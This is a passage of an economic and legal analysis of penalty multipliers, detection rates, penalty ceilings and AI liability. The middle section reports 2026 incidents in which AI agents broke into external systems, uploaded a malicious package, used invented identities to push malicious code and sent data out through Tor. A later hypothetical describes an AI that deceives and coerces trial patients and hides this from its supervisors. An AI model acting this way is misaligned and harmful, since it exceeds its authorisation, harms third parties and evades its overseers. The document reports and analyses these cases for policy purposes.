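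Firms come and go, so Ormosi used a version that allows for departures. Write c for the yearly chance that the authority catches a firm, and s for the chance that a firm stays catchable from one year to the next. A firm might stop being catchable because it closes, gives up collusion for good or learns to avoid capture. Consider one that the authority catches in the first and third years of a four-year period, but not in the second or fourth. With constant rates, and starting from the first capture, the chance of that history is

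s(1 − c) × sc × (1 − sc)

The firm stayed catchable in the second and third years, escaping detection in the second and getting caught in the third. In the fourth year it either left or escaped detection, and the last factor covers both possibilities. Ormosi used a program to search for the rates that make the combined histories of all the firms most likely.

The data, which run up to 2005, covered 110 European Commission cases and 492 firms, 94 of them repeat offenders. In the best-fitting model, c varied from year to year, but was below 20% in all but three years and often below 10%. Firms had a 29% chance of remaining catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88% in other years. Ormosi later published the method in a journal article, *A Tip of the Iceberg* (2014). Ormosi's deposited data for that version cover 588 firms from 1985 to 2009.

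These rates are also yearly, and they apply to firms rather than cartels. The 2011 paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that authorities discover less than one-fifth of all cartels. This does not follow from the yearly rates, because a firm that colluded for six years with a steady 15% yearly chance of being caught would have a 62% chance of being caught at some point.

Ormosi regards the rates as an upper bound, reasoning that firms the Commission has never caught must be at least as hard to catch as those it has. But the model counts a firm as catchable even in years when it pauses its collusion, which lowers the estimated rate. The method also assumes that captures are independent, whereas a single raid can expose several firms or cartels. Ormosi tested for this, judged the problem tolerable and widened the margins of error.

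Two other figures at least refer to the right quantity. In a public comment arguing for tougher US fines, the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, says that authorities probably catch and convict no more than 25% of cartels (AAI 2014). This rate is per offence and would give a multiplier of at least four, but the duration studies alone cannot support it. Davies and Ormosi estimate by simulation that undetected cartel harm is at least twice the detected harm. On that estimate, authorities detect no more than a third of the harm, so the multiplier should be at least three even if every detected cartel pays.

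### One penalty for firms with different detection rates

Even a good estimate of p is usually an average. Suppose half of all firms face a detection rate of 0.05 and the other half 0.25, and each does 10 million euros of harm. An authority that can tell them apart should fine each firm in the first half 200 million and each firm in the second half 40 million. If it cannot, it should divide the harm by the average detection rate of 0.15, which gives a fine of about 67 million. Firms as a group then pay for the harm they do, but each firm in the first half expects to pay only 3.3 million, and each firm in the second half 16.7 million.

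It is tempting to average the multipliers instead. They are 20 and 4, so the average is 12 and the fine 120 million. Firms would then expect to pay 18 million on average for a harm of 10 million. The mistake is to give both groups equal weight when the authority will catch five times as many firms from one as from the other. Out of 100 firms in each group it catches 5 and 25. Averaging the multiplier over those 30 firms gives

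(5 × 20 + 25 × 4) / 30 = 6.7

which is the same as dividing by 0.15. There are 200 firms doing harm for every 30 that pay, so each payment has to cover 6.7 harms.

The fine of 67 million gives every firm the right incentive if firms don't know which group they belong to, since each then expects a 15% chance of paying. If they do know, no single fine can be right for both groups. At 67 million, a well-hidden firm will do 10 million of harm to gain 7 million, while an exposed firm will give up conduct that would do the same harm but gain it 15 million. The least wasteful fine then depends on what firms stand to gain. If gains are spread evenly over the relevant range, it is about 46 million, well below h/0.15, because raising the fine increases the expected penalty five times as much for exposed firms as for hidden ones.

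The authority may instead be unsure about a single rate that applies to every firm, and think p is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. The errors then no longer offset each other across firms, and a fine of 67 million will deter either all of them too little or all of them too much.

### The AI incidents disclosed in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' computers without permission. The dates in these disclosures show how long such an incident can stay hidden.

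In one case, an OpenAI agent looking up figures on medical spending worked around the access controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the company's account, reports that OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing earlier agent activity. The review followed a July break-in by OpenAI models at the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The prime minister made the incident public two weeks later, according to Jose and Thomas's *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026).

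The government had not noticed the intrusion on its own, and Jose and Thomas report that an investigation will examine why. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* adds that the agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found its incidents in much the same way. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations during what it had been told was a simulated hacking exercise. The earliest took place in April and went unnoticed for around three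 months. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. In another part of the account, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and it ran on 15 real systems. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour. That counts as noticing, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone had attributed the package to Claude before the company's own review.

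Such cases cannot be used to calculate p because the total number of harms, found and unfound, is unknown. Five disclosures could be all of five incidents or a tenth of fifty. Disclosed cases alone would put the first link at 100%, since somebody noticed every one of them. Disclosure also does not guarantee a penalty. Australia still has to decide whether to pursue OpenAI, and Jose and Thomas quote Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, who wants policymakers to consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before they write new ones.

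The delays are not a reliable guide either. An incident from June that takes a year to discover could not have appeared in September's disclosures, so the known delays are shorter than the true ones. If companies delete their logs after a few months, some incidents will also become impossible to discover, much as some cartels in the cartel studies collapse before anyone finds them. Short delays among the known cases could then mean either that companies find incidents quickly or that they never find the ones they miss early on.

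The discoveries are not independent either. The Hugging Face disclosure set off the reviews that found both the Australian and the Anthropic incidents, so one discovery raised the detection rate for a group of older incidents. Jose and Thomas mention that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of agents reaching external systems. The growing list could reflect more incidents or more searching. Ormosi makes the same point about cartels, where a rise in cases can mean that detection has improved or that deterrence has weakened. So far, the list also depends on what developers choose to look for and, unless a law requires disclosure, what they choose to report.

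The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had complete logs of its own incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking exercise with access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

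Here the total number of runs is known, and unauthorised action occurred in 8% of them. It occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with other models. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

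These percentages measure how often the behaviour occurred, not p, which is the chance of a penalty once harm has occurred. AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff found the other actions when they went through the logs. One alert from ten bad runs does not establish a detection rate of one in ten, because AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and the other nine had no further chance to set off an alarm. A company using the same models might have no comparable monitoring. The maintainer who refused the code had noticed an attack, but would have had difficulty tracing the invented identities behind it to a British government laboratory.

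Anthropic's review comes a little closer to measuring detection because it found incidents that nobody had complained about, so it is possible to count the victims who already knew. Neither of the two did. With so few cases, this result is compatible with victims noticing up to 78% of such intrusions, at the usual 95% confidence level.

For a usable estimate, reviewers would need to look for harms in a random sample of logs from ordinary use, then check whether victims or regulators had already traced each one to the developer. The sample would have to be large. Anthropic found about one bad run in every 23,500, and if ordinary use had the same rate, reviewers would have to read about 235,000 logs to find ten bad runs. They could plant known violations among the logs to learn what share they miss. If they caught 80% of the planted ones, they would divide their count of real incidents by 0.8.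 That correction would still be too small if real violations are harder to recognise than planted ones, for instance because the agent never mentions breaking a rule in its written reasoning.

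## Checking whether the full penalty can be imposed

Dividing the harm by the detection rate can produce a sum that no court or regulator is able to collect. Call the penalty ceiling F, meaning the most that an authority can impose. The offender's wealth may set it, or a statute, a constitution or contract law, and where several of these apply, the lowest one counts. The full penalty h/p fits under the ceiling only if

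p ≥ h/F

If the harm h is 10 million euros and the ceiling F is 15 million, p must be at least h/F, or about 0.67. In the running example, p is only 0.5, so the company expects to pay p × F, or 7.5 million, which is less than the harm. If F is smaller than h, h/F is above one and no detection rate is high enough.

An authority can use this test without a good estimate of p. It works out the lowest detection rate at which the penalty would still be large enough, then judges whether the real rate could plausibly be that high. American antitrust law, for instance, triples damages, so damages alone are enough only if at least a third of cartel harm leads to payment. They would be too low if the American Antitrust Institute's figure of no more than 25% is right.

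### What the offender can pay

Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. That person treats it as a liability of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, and may spend too little on safety.

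Limited liability lowers the maximum penalty further, since shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. If a group worth a billion euros runs a risky AI service through a subsidiary that has 8 million euros, F is usually 8 million.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose to separate two problems that economists have often treated as one: injurers who escape and injurers who cannot pay. The distinction matters because the multiplier makes up for the chance of escape but not for an inability to pay. A company with 5 million euros and a one-in-two chance of being caught expects to lose 2.5 million whether the penalty is 10 million, 20 million or 200 million.

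The liability rule affects how much wealth is enough. Suppose the managers of a company can cut the chance of a 10 million euro harm from 40% to 10%, at a cost in effort that they value at 2 million, and p is 50%. Under strict liability, the effort reduces the company's expected payment by 0.5 × 0.3 × F, so the company needs assets of at least 13.3 million before the effort pays off. Under fault-based liability, a careful company pays nothing, so the effort saves it 0.5 × 0.4 × F, and assets of 10 million are enough. Shavell proves the general result: as assets rise, injurers begin to take proper care sooner under fault-based liability than under strict liability, and they do so before their assets reach the size of the harm. (Strict liability needs only 13.3 million here because the effort is a bargain, preventing 3 million of expected harm for 2 million. To induce a precaution that cost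 nearly 3 million, the company would need nearly the full 20 million.)

Liability insurance could raise the amount a company can pay, where the law lets companies insure against the penalty. But a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. In the running example, a company with 15 million euros expects to lose 7.5 million if uninsured, while a fair premium for full cover would be 10 million. The extra 2.5 million would pay for losses that otherwise fall on somebody else. In Shavell's model, risk-neutral injurers never buy cover when their assets are less than the harm, and risk-averse injurers buy it only once their assets pass a critical level.

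A legislature can require companies to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets, and Shavell (2005) analyses both. Compulsory insurance makes a company bear the full expected cost of a risky activity through the premium. Whether the company takes more care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check that a factory has installed a safety device and lower the premium, but it cannot easily check how well the factory trains its staff. If the premium doesn't depend on care, insurance removes some of the reason to be careful. Asset requirements avoid that problem but can keep out small firms whose activities are worth more than the harm they do.

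### Companies that lower their own ceiling

A company can also arrange to be judgment-proof. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe the New York taxi trade of the 1990s, when accidents rose by 41% and many victims could not collect what courts had awarded them. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions, the licences to run a cab, worth about $275,000 each, that little remained for victims to seize. Large fleets also split themselves into companies with two or three medallions each. One victim with a permanent disability was awarded $3.2 million and settled for $132,000.

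Che and Spier explain how borrowing takes money from victims. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and earns another $200 in cash. The business has a one-in-ten chance of causing an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim in bankruptcy, it takes the medallion after an accident and the victim gets the $200. The lender runs no risk and charges no interest, so the entrepreneur expects to make 90% of $200, or $180. If the victim has first claim instead, he takes all $500. The lender then demands $333 back to cover its risk, and the entrepreneur expects to make only $150. The entrepreneur's extra $30 when the lender comes first equals the victim's average loss, which is a tenth of the $300 medallion.

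Che and Spier favour paying lenders before accident victims up to a fixed limit, with any debt beyond that ranking behind the victims. For a given amount of borrowing, lenders who are paid first charge less interest, so the entrepreneur has more to lose in an accident and a better reason to prevent one. The limit is needed because entrepreneurs who can put lenders first will otherwise borrow too much and pay the money out as dividends or spend it on perks.

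A multiplier increases the reward for these arrangements. If a company with 30 million euros moves 22 million out of reach, only 8 million is left to collect. Without a multiplier, the penalty equals the 10 million euro harm, and moving the money cuts the expected payment from 5 million to 4 million, a saving of 1 million. When a multiplier raises the penalty to 20 million, the expected payment falls from 10 million to 4 million, a saving of 6 million. An authority should therefore calculate F from what will be left when it collects, which may be much less than the company's current accounts show. Che and Spier cite work by Boyd and Ingberman, who found that punitive damages can make judgment-proof firms less careful.

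A company may be able to pay each penalty separately but not all of them at once. Suppose a company with 100 million euros does ten separate harms of 10 million each, and the detection rate is 50%. Each penalty is 20 million, which the company could pay. But if one investigation uncovers either all ten harms or none, the company will owe either 200 million or nothing. Since it has only 100 million, it expects to pay 50 million for 100 million of harm. AI developers may face this situation because copies of one model share the same faults, and one discovery can expose a whole group of older incidents, as happened in the reviews after the Hugging Face break-in.

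### The US Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages

Judgment-proofness can come from the law as well as from a lack of money, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out, because a legal cap on liability has the same effect on an injurer as an empty bank account. In the United States, the most important caps on punitive damages come from the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution's guarantee of due process. If courts allow punitive damages of up to r times compensatory damages, and compensatory damages equal the harm, the ceiling is (1 + r) × h and the test becomes

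p ≥ 1/(1 + r)

The Court was lenient at first. In 1991 it accepted a ratio of four to one, which covers detection rates down to 20%. *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Del Rossi and Viscusi, 2009) notes that two years later the Court upheld an award with a ratio above 526, which covers detection rates down to about 0.2%.

In BMW v. Gore (1996), the Supreme Court changed course and found a punitive award grossly excessive. A buyer had learned that BMW repainted his new car before selling it, and he won $4,000 in compensatory damages and eventually $2 million in punitive damages. The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how punitive damages compared with the harm, and what penalties legislatures set for similar conduct. It named no maximum ratio, and it said that a higher ratio might be justified where an injury is hard to detect.

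In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Court came closer to setting a numerical limit. An insurance company had refused to settle claims against its customers, who later sued it and won $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court overturned the punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. At nine to one, a claimant can recover ten times the harm, which is enough for the full penalty if p is at least 0.1.

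The Utah court whose judgment was under review had used the reasoning behind the multiplier, arguing that State Farm would be punished in at most one in 50,000 cases. Taken literally, that rate would call for damages of $50 billion. The Supreme Court replied that the argument had little to do with the Campbells' harm. It repeated that hard-to-detect injuries might justify a higher ratio, but also said that where compensatory damages are substantial, a ratio of one to one may be the most that due process allows. A harm of 10 million would presumably count as substantial, so in the running example the full penalty may be allowed only if p is 0.5 or more.

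Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker (2008), which arose from the Exxon Valdez oil spill, limited punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages in maritime cases of that kind. Justice Ginsburg, who dissented in part, asked whether the Court would later impose the same limit everywhere. For the spill itself, the limit allowed more than the multiplier formula, which called for almost no punitive damages because a wrecked tanker was sure to be noticed and p was therefore close to one.

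That conclusion assumes that compensatory damages covered the whole harm. Calandrillo argues in *Penalizing Punitive Damages* that they did not, because maritime law excluded much of the economic loss to fishermen and tourism, and other rules barred claims for emotional and cultural harm. (He contributed to a brief in the case supporting punitive damages against Exxon.) If compensatory damages cover only half the harm, a one-to-one ratio makes the total equal to the harm, which is enough only if detection is certain (p = 1). A nine-to-one ratio makes the total five times the harm, which is enough only if p is at least 20%.

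Calandrillo thinks that a limit of ten times the harm makes no economic sense, because the right ratio depends on the chance of escaping detection. In *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, Hersch and Viscusi criticise the Court's method in Exxon, which used the median ratio in samples of past verdicts as a guide to a fair upper limit. The median reflects what juries have usually awarded, and companies that escape detection never appear in the verdicts.

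In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court restricted the justification for an award as well as its size. Del Rossi and Viscusi summarise the rule as allowing a jury to consider harm to people outside the lawsuit when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was, but not when it decides how much the defendant should pay. This makes the multiplier harder to defend in court. A lawyer can still argue that a company with a one-in-two chance of escaping liability needs to face double damages if it is to take care, but not that the second half of the award pays for the victims who never found out, even though the amount is the same.

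The limits have had a large effect on the biggest awards. Del Rossi and Viscusi found 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million between 1985 and 2008, averaging $3 billion. After State Farm, the number of such awards, their total value and their ratio to compensatory damages all fell. Limiting punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages would eliminate most of these awards. But the earlier awards did not necessarily follow the multiplier. In one case an individual smoker won $28 billion, about 43,000 times her compensatory damages, which would be right only if the company were held liable about once in every 43,000 times. Many US states also cap punitive damages by statute. McMichael and Viscusi (2017), in *The Punitive Damages Calculus*, find that these caps reduce the size of awards without changing how often courts make them.

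### Fine limits in AI statutes

The Court's ratios apply to damages that private claimants win, while statutes usually cap regulators' fines. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of 500 million euros, the ceiling is 15 million, so the full penalty for a harm of 10 million can be imposed only if the detection rate is at least 0.67. For a provider with a turnover of 40 billion, the ceiling is 1.2 billion, so a detection rate of 0.0083, or one harm in 120, is enough.

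The ceiling depends on the provider's size, so it can be too low for a small company but high enough for a large one that does the same harm. At a detection rate of 10%, the full penalty for the 10 million euro harm is 100 million, which the Commission could impose only on a provider with a turnover above 3.3 billion. Large providers can also cause greater harm. For a harm of 1 billion euros, the Commission could impose the full penalty on the provider with a turnover of 40 billion only if the detection rate were at least 83%. The Act also requires the fine to be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the infringement and contains no instruction to divide by p, so the Commission may set a fine well below the maximum.

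Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have far lower ceilings. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These maximums apply to each violation of the developer's duties and do not rise with the resulting harm. For a harm of $10 million, a single $1 million penalty is too small at any detection rate, since it equals only a tenth of the harm. To reach the full penalty at $1 million per violation, the state would have to prove ten violations if detection were certain and twenty if p were 0.5.

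These penalties may still be large enough for the offences they address. If a developer's failure to report an incident does $200,000 of harm by delaying the response, a $1 million ceiling is high enough at any detection rate above 20%. Reporting duties also help authorities find harms. But a state that wanted developers to pay for the harm itself would have to rely on damages under its ordinary liability law.

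### Penalty clauses in contracts

A customer can try to avoid statutory ceilings by writing the multiplier into a contract. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft its advice and promises that its own lawyers will catch the mistakes. The client can ask for a fixed payment if they miss one. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer 2026) models such promises. If the client can prove only a fraction θ of the failures, the payment must be at least the loss divided by θ to compensate the client fully on average, which is the h/p formula with θ in place of p.

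Courts in England and the United States strike down agreed damages that they regard as a penalty, and they may do so when a sum exceeds the loss only because failures are hard to prove. If m is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce, the full penalty can be imposed only if the probability of detection, θ, is at least 1/m.

| Legal setting | Bauer's value for m | Lowest workable θ |
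|---|---|---|
| United States, between businesses | 1 | 100% |
| Germany, standard terms | 1.05 | 95% |
| Austria, negotiated since 2007 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Switzerland | 1.5 to 3 | 33% to 67% |
| England | 3 (range 1.2 to 4) | 33% (range 25% to 83%) |
| Germany, negotiated between merchants | no fixed limit | depends on the provider's wealth |

Bauer calls these values scenarios, not estimates. The English figure could be anywhere in the range shown, and it relies on a case in which the courts upheld a default interest rate of four times the normal rate. He also declares a business interest, since he founded and runs a compliance advisory firm and has published a practitioner book that draws on this research. But the legal contrast doesn't depend on his numbers. German merchants can generally enforce a penalty they have negotiated with each other, while an equivalent clause between American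 businesses may be void.

The full penalty can be imposed only if courts will enforce it and the provider can pay it. In Bauer's calibration for British legal research, courts would enforce a large enough multiple, but the provider would run out of money before paying it in full, so the client expects to recover only the equivalent of 10,000 euros on a stake of 12,500. Of the ten combinations of profession and market that he examined in England and the United States, only British software development and British auditing met both conditions.

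In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) defines the effective multiple as the smaller of what courts will enforce and what the provider can pay, each measured against the value at stake. A large enough penalty is harder to impose if the client checks the provider's work with a tool built on the same AI model, since the tool may share the errors it is supposed to find. If shared errors cut the detection probability θ from 50% to 30%, the required multiple rises from 2 to 3.3, which is above Bauer's central value for England.

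Bauer also argues that the two limits can affect each other. English courts ask whether a clause protects a legitimate interest, and a court may see an interest in keeping skilled people behind an AI system only if clients are paying for it. If insurers withdraw cover, providers can no longer back large promises, the market for those promises disappears, and courts see no interest to protect. In his baseline calibration, once the multiple that providers can afford falls below about 1.77, the enforceable multiple drops to 1, and θ would have to be 100% instead of 56%. If insurers stay out long enough, the enforceable multiple remains at 1 even after they return. This is speculative, since Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest.

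### When the maximum already applies to small offences

A ceiling on penalties also distorts the choice between a smaller and a larger harm. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) observed that a thief who would lose his hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000. He used the term "marginal deterrence" for the extra discouragement that a law attaches to the worse offence, and argued that expected penalties must rise with the size of the offence to preserve it.

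If penalties are capped at 15 million euros and the detection rate is 50%, the full penalty reaches the cap at a harm of 7.5 million. Marginal deterrence ends there, because every larger harm has the same expected penalty of 7.5 million. A company that has decided to risk a harm of 10 million therefore has no legal reason to avoid one of 50 million, and will choose the larger harm for any additional profit.

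If the ceiling applies to each offence separately, companies also have a reason to combine offences. Ten harms of 10 million euros each would bring a total expected penalty of 75 million, while a single harm of 100 million would bring 7.5 million. Stigler noticed a similar incentive even without a ceiling, because frequent offenders are more likely to be caught at least once. At a detection rate of 10%, someone who offends ten times has a 65% chance of being caught at least once, so criminals do better with a few large attempts than with many small ones.

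Stigler expected the state to pursue serious offenders more tenaciously, which restores some of the difference in expected penalties. If p rises from 0.5 for the 10 million euro harm to 0.8 for the 50 million euro harm, the expected penalty rises from 7.5 million to 12 million. The authority can also reduce the penalty for the smaller harm. If p is 0.5 for both harms, charging 5 million for the smaller and 15 million for the larger makes the expected penalty 5 million lower for the smaller harm, which gives the company a reason to choose it. But the expected penalty for the smaller harm falls to 2.5 million, so more companies will cause it. Once the ceiling binds, the authority has to decide whether deterring the smaller harm matters more than steering companies away from the larger one.

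### Whether jurors will apply the multiplier

Even if a penalty is legal and affordable, someone must be willing to impose it, and in American courts that is often a jury. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested whether jurors take the detection rate into account in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, a 1999 working paper published in a journal the following year. They gave 699 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, three injury cases each, about a child's medicine, a surgeon and a car's steering. The company had already been ordered to pay $200,000 in compensatory damages. According to the descriptions, companies end up paying in one in 100, one in ten or one in five such situations. Participants then chose an amount of punitive damages.

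| Stated detection rate | Average punitive award | Punitive damages under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $893,769 | $19,800,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $973,268 | $1,800,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $1,012,069 | $800,000 |

The detection rate made no statistically significant difference, and the small trend in the averages was the opposite of what the multiplier requires. The averages were calculated from the logarithms of the awards so that a few enormous ones would not dominate. The oil company Exxon, which was fighting its own punitive award at the time, paid for this experiment. The design was still a fair test of the multiplier, because the detection rate was the only number that varied and the instructions listed deterrence as a purpose of the award.

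Participants may not have known how the detection rate should affect the award. Viscusi (2000), in *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, tested this by giving the formula to 353 people eligible for jury service and asking them to apply it to a series of cases. Only a small minority arrived at the right award. When participants saw an amount requested by a plaintiff's lawyer, or news reports of similar awards, they tended to follow those figures instead of the formula.

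People who understand the formula may still reject it. Schkade and colleagues asked 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the economic theory of deterrence, about two policies. In one, the tax authority had fewer agents in Utah than in California and proposed higher penalties in Utah to make up for it. In the other, a judge cancelled $300,000 in punitive damages against a grossly reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue. 75% of the students rejected the tax policy, and 84% rejected the judge's decision. Sunstein later summed up this line of research by calling people intuitive retributivists.

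Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticizes the book that collected much of this research for "avoidance, error and overreaching". The participants in Phoenix wrote down their awards individually, whereas real jurors deliberate. Schkade and colleagues accept that a jury might pursue deterrence if explicitly told to. They also leave open whether the students objected mainly to the unequal treatment of two states, and whether a general rise in penalties after a budget cut would have bothered them as much. Schkade and colleagues still expect strong public resistance to policies built on the multiplier.

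Another fairness objection is that the multiplier makes an offender who is caught pay for harms that went unpunished. Calandrillo replies that the award makes up for the times the same defendant escaped punishment. This is correct for a company that does the same harm many times, because its penalties add up to roughly the harm it has done.

The reply is weaker for a company that did harm only once. If two companies each do 10 million euros of harm and only one is caught, that company pays 20 million, half of which corresponds to harm the other company did. A defender of the multiplier can say that both companies faced the same risk when they acted, and that in Utah and California the higher penalty makes the expected penalties equal. But the students may well have cared about the penalties that people actually pay.

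Schkade and colleagues suggest that a government determined to use the multiplier could move penalty decisions from juries to agencies, whose officials would apply it regardless of public opinion. They also mention that the government could keep the policy secret. Secrecy would spare it some criticism, but companies that do not know about the multiplier have no reason to take it into account, so the government would lose the deterrence it wanted.

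## Charging near misses for catastrophes no court could compensate

A catastrophe is the extreme case of harm exceeding the penalty ceiling. Suppose an AI system could do 10 trillion euros of harm, and its developer can pay at most 50 billion. By the test p ≥ h/F, charging the full penalty would require a detection rate of 200, but the rate cannot exceed one. Everybody would notice such a harm, yet the developer would pay only 0.5% of it. If the catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the expected harm is 10 million euros and the developer's expected payment is 50,000 euros. No multiplier can raise that payment, because the developer would already be paying all it can.

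In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, the Touro University law professor describes some harms as "practically non-compensable", including losses too big for any company or insurer to pay, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and human extinction. As he understands it, insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators use. Weil would start with a low threshold for non-compensable harm and let companies prove that they can insure more. A company with $100 billion of cover would then face ordinary damages for harms up to that size, and only the risk of larger harms would need special treatment.

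His solution is to collect the money earlier, from companies whose systems have caused a small harm that could easily have been enormous. He proposed this in a paper that first circulated in 2024. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, under the new title *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

### Weil's formula

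Weil's main example is an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Patients fall ill and sue. The people who deployed the system could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a numerical example. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient also receives $20 million in punitive damages.

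He states the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the total expected harm that no court could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's actions, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, CP/CT is one hundredth and EP/EA is presumably 1, which gives the $20 million.

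Like h/p, this formula makes a company pay for more than the harm before the court. Dividing by p makes up for harms that escaped a penalty, whereas Weil's charge makes up for a harm that has not happened and for which nobody could collect damages if it did.

### How large the charge has to be

Take the developer from the start of this section, whose figures are invented. Its system creates an expected catastrophic harm of 10 million euros, which is N. Suppose the same fault has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a near miss. For the developer to expect to pay 10 million, each near miss must carry a charge of

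10 million / 0.001 = 10 billion euros

The 0.001 in this division is the chance that the near miss happens, not the chance of detection, p, in h/p. If only half of near misses ended in a penalty, the court would also have to divide by p = 0.5, and the charge would be 20 billion.

Weil's drug-trial figures leave out this division. A total of $2 billion is right only if the developer was certain to cause a near miss. If the chance was one in ten when it deployed the system, its expected payment was $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the total should have been $20 billion. His formula gives the larger figure if CT is the harm expected at the outset, as he defines it. A one-in-ten chance of $10 million of harm makes CT $1 million, so each patient receives $200 million. But he also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system actually did, which makes CT $10 million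 and gives the smaller figure. A statute based on the formula would have to specify which definition of CT applies.

### Whether companies would suppress the warnings

Suppose a legislature fixes the charge at 10 billion euros per near miss, and the developer finds a way to make near misses ten times rarer without changing the risk of catastrophe. Its expected charge falls from 10 million euros to 1 million, so it saves 9 million euros by eliminating most of the warnings that near misses provide.

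Developers could easily face this choice. In the AXRP interview, Weil describes a company whose tests show that a new model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. The company can cheaply train away the specific failure it noticed, which almost certainly leaves the underlying problem in place. More expensive options include retraining the model or waiting for better safety research. Suppose a cheap patch costs 1 million euros and makes only near misses ten times rarer, while a deeper repair costs 8 million and makes both near misses and catastrophes ten times rarer. In millions of euros:

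| Developer's choice | Cost | Expected catastrophic harm | Expected charge if fixed at 10 billion | Expected charge if recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cheap patch | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Deeper repair | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a fixed charge, the patch costs the developer 2 million in all and the repair costs 9 million, so the developer chooses the patch. The last column shows the charge recalculated from the actual chance of a near miss. After the patch, that chance is one in ten thousand, so each near miss carries a charge of 100 billion. The patch now costs the developer 11 million in all, so it chooses the repair.

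Weil's formula recalculates in this way if CT is the expected harm. He points out that measures that reduce CT without reducing N then do not change the expected punitive damages, unless they eliminate compensable harm altogether. Craswell's recalculated multiplier works on the same principle.

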